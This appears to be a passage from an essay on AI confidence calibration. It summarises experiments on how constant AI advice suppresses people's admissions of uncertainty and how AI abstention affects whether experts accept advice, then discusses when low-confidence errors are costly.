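*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small details in films, and the AI almost always got them wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for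 wrong ones helped only a little.

A model that always offers its best guess could therefore stop people from noticing what they don't know. The experiments didn't vary how confident the AI sounded, so they don't show whether a label such as "10% likely" would have prevented this. They are strong evidence against making a model answer without stating its confidence.

Constant advice can also be tiring. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions. Some participants were told that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful, and it withheld advice on two of their first six decisions. On the last two decisions, where everyone received advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted it 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38% if it hadn't. For everyone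 else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers attribute the experts' response to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgment. All the advice was good, and the AI abstained at random, so differences in advice quality can't explain the result. But the experiment compared silence with full recommendations. A short list of low-confidence leads might be less tiring, especially if users could choose when to open it.

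### When only confident errors are costly

Errors at low confidence are harmless if every answer below the threshold is treated the same way, and would still be treated that way if the user knew the true probabilities. The postcode machine meets this condition when a clerk reads every rejected letter afresh. A program that acts only above a threshold also meets it. Such programs may be unable to use hedged prose. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) raises this difficulty, along with the objection that abstention can withhold valuable information.

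The condition fails when a quick check could save a long search, when the user's own guess is no better than the model's, or when an unlikely answer would be dangerous to overlook. General-purpose assistants face all three situations, often in the same conversation.

Even where the condition holds, the tolerance should apply only to answers that are unlikely to be right. If the model states 50% for an answer with a 95% chance of being right, the calibration error occurs at low stated confidence, but the user still loses a good answer. The photograph experiment shows that such losses can be as large as those from overconfidence.

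Evidence that people misuse low confidence scores supports withholding some scores from them, but not making the scores less accurate. A developer can hide an answer with 40% confidence from a user who is likely to rely on it, and still use the 40% to decide whether the system should search again or refer the question to an expert.
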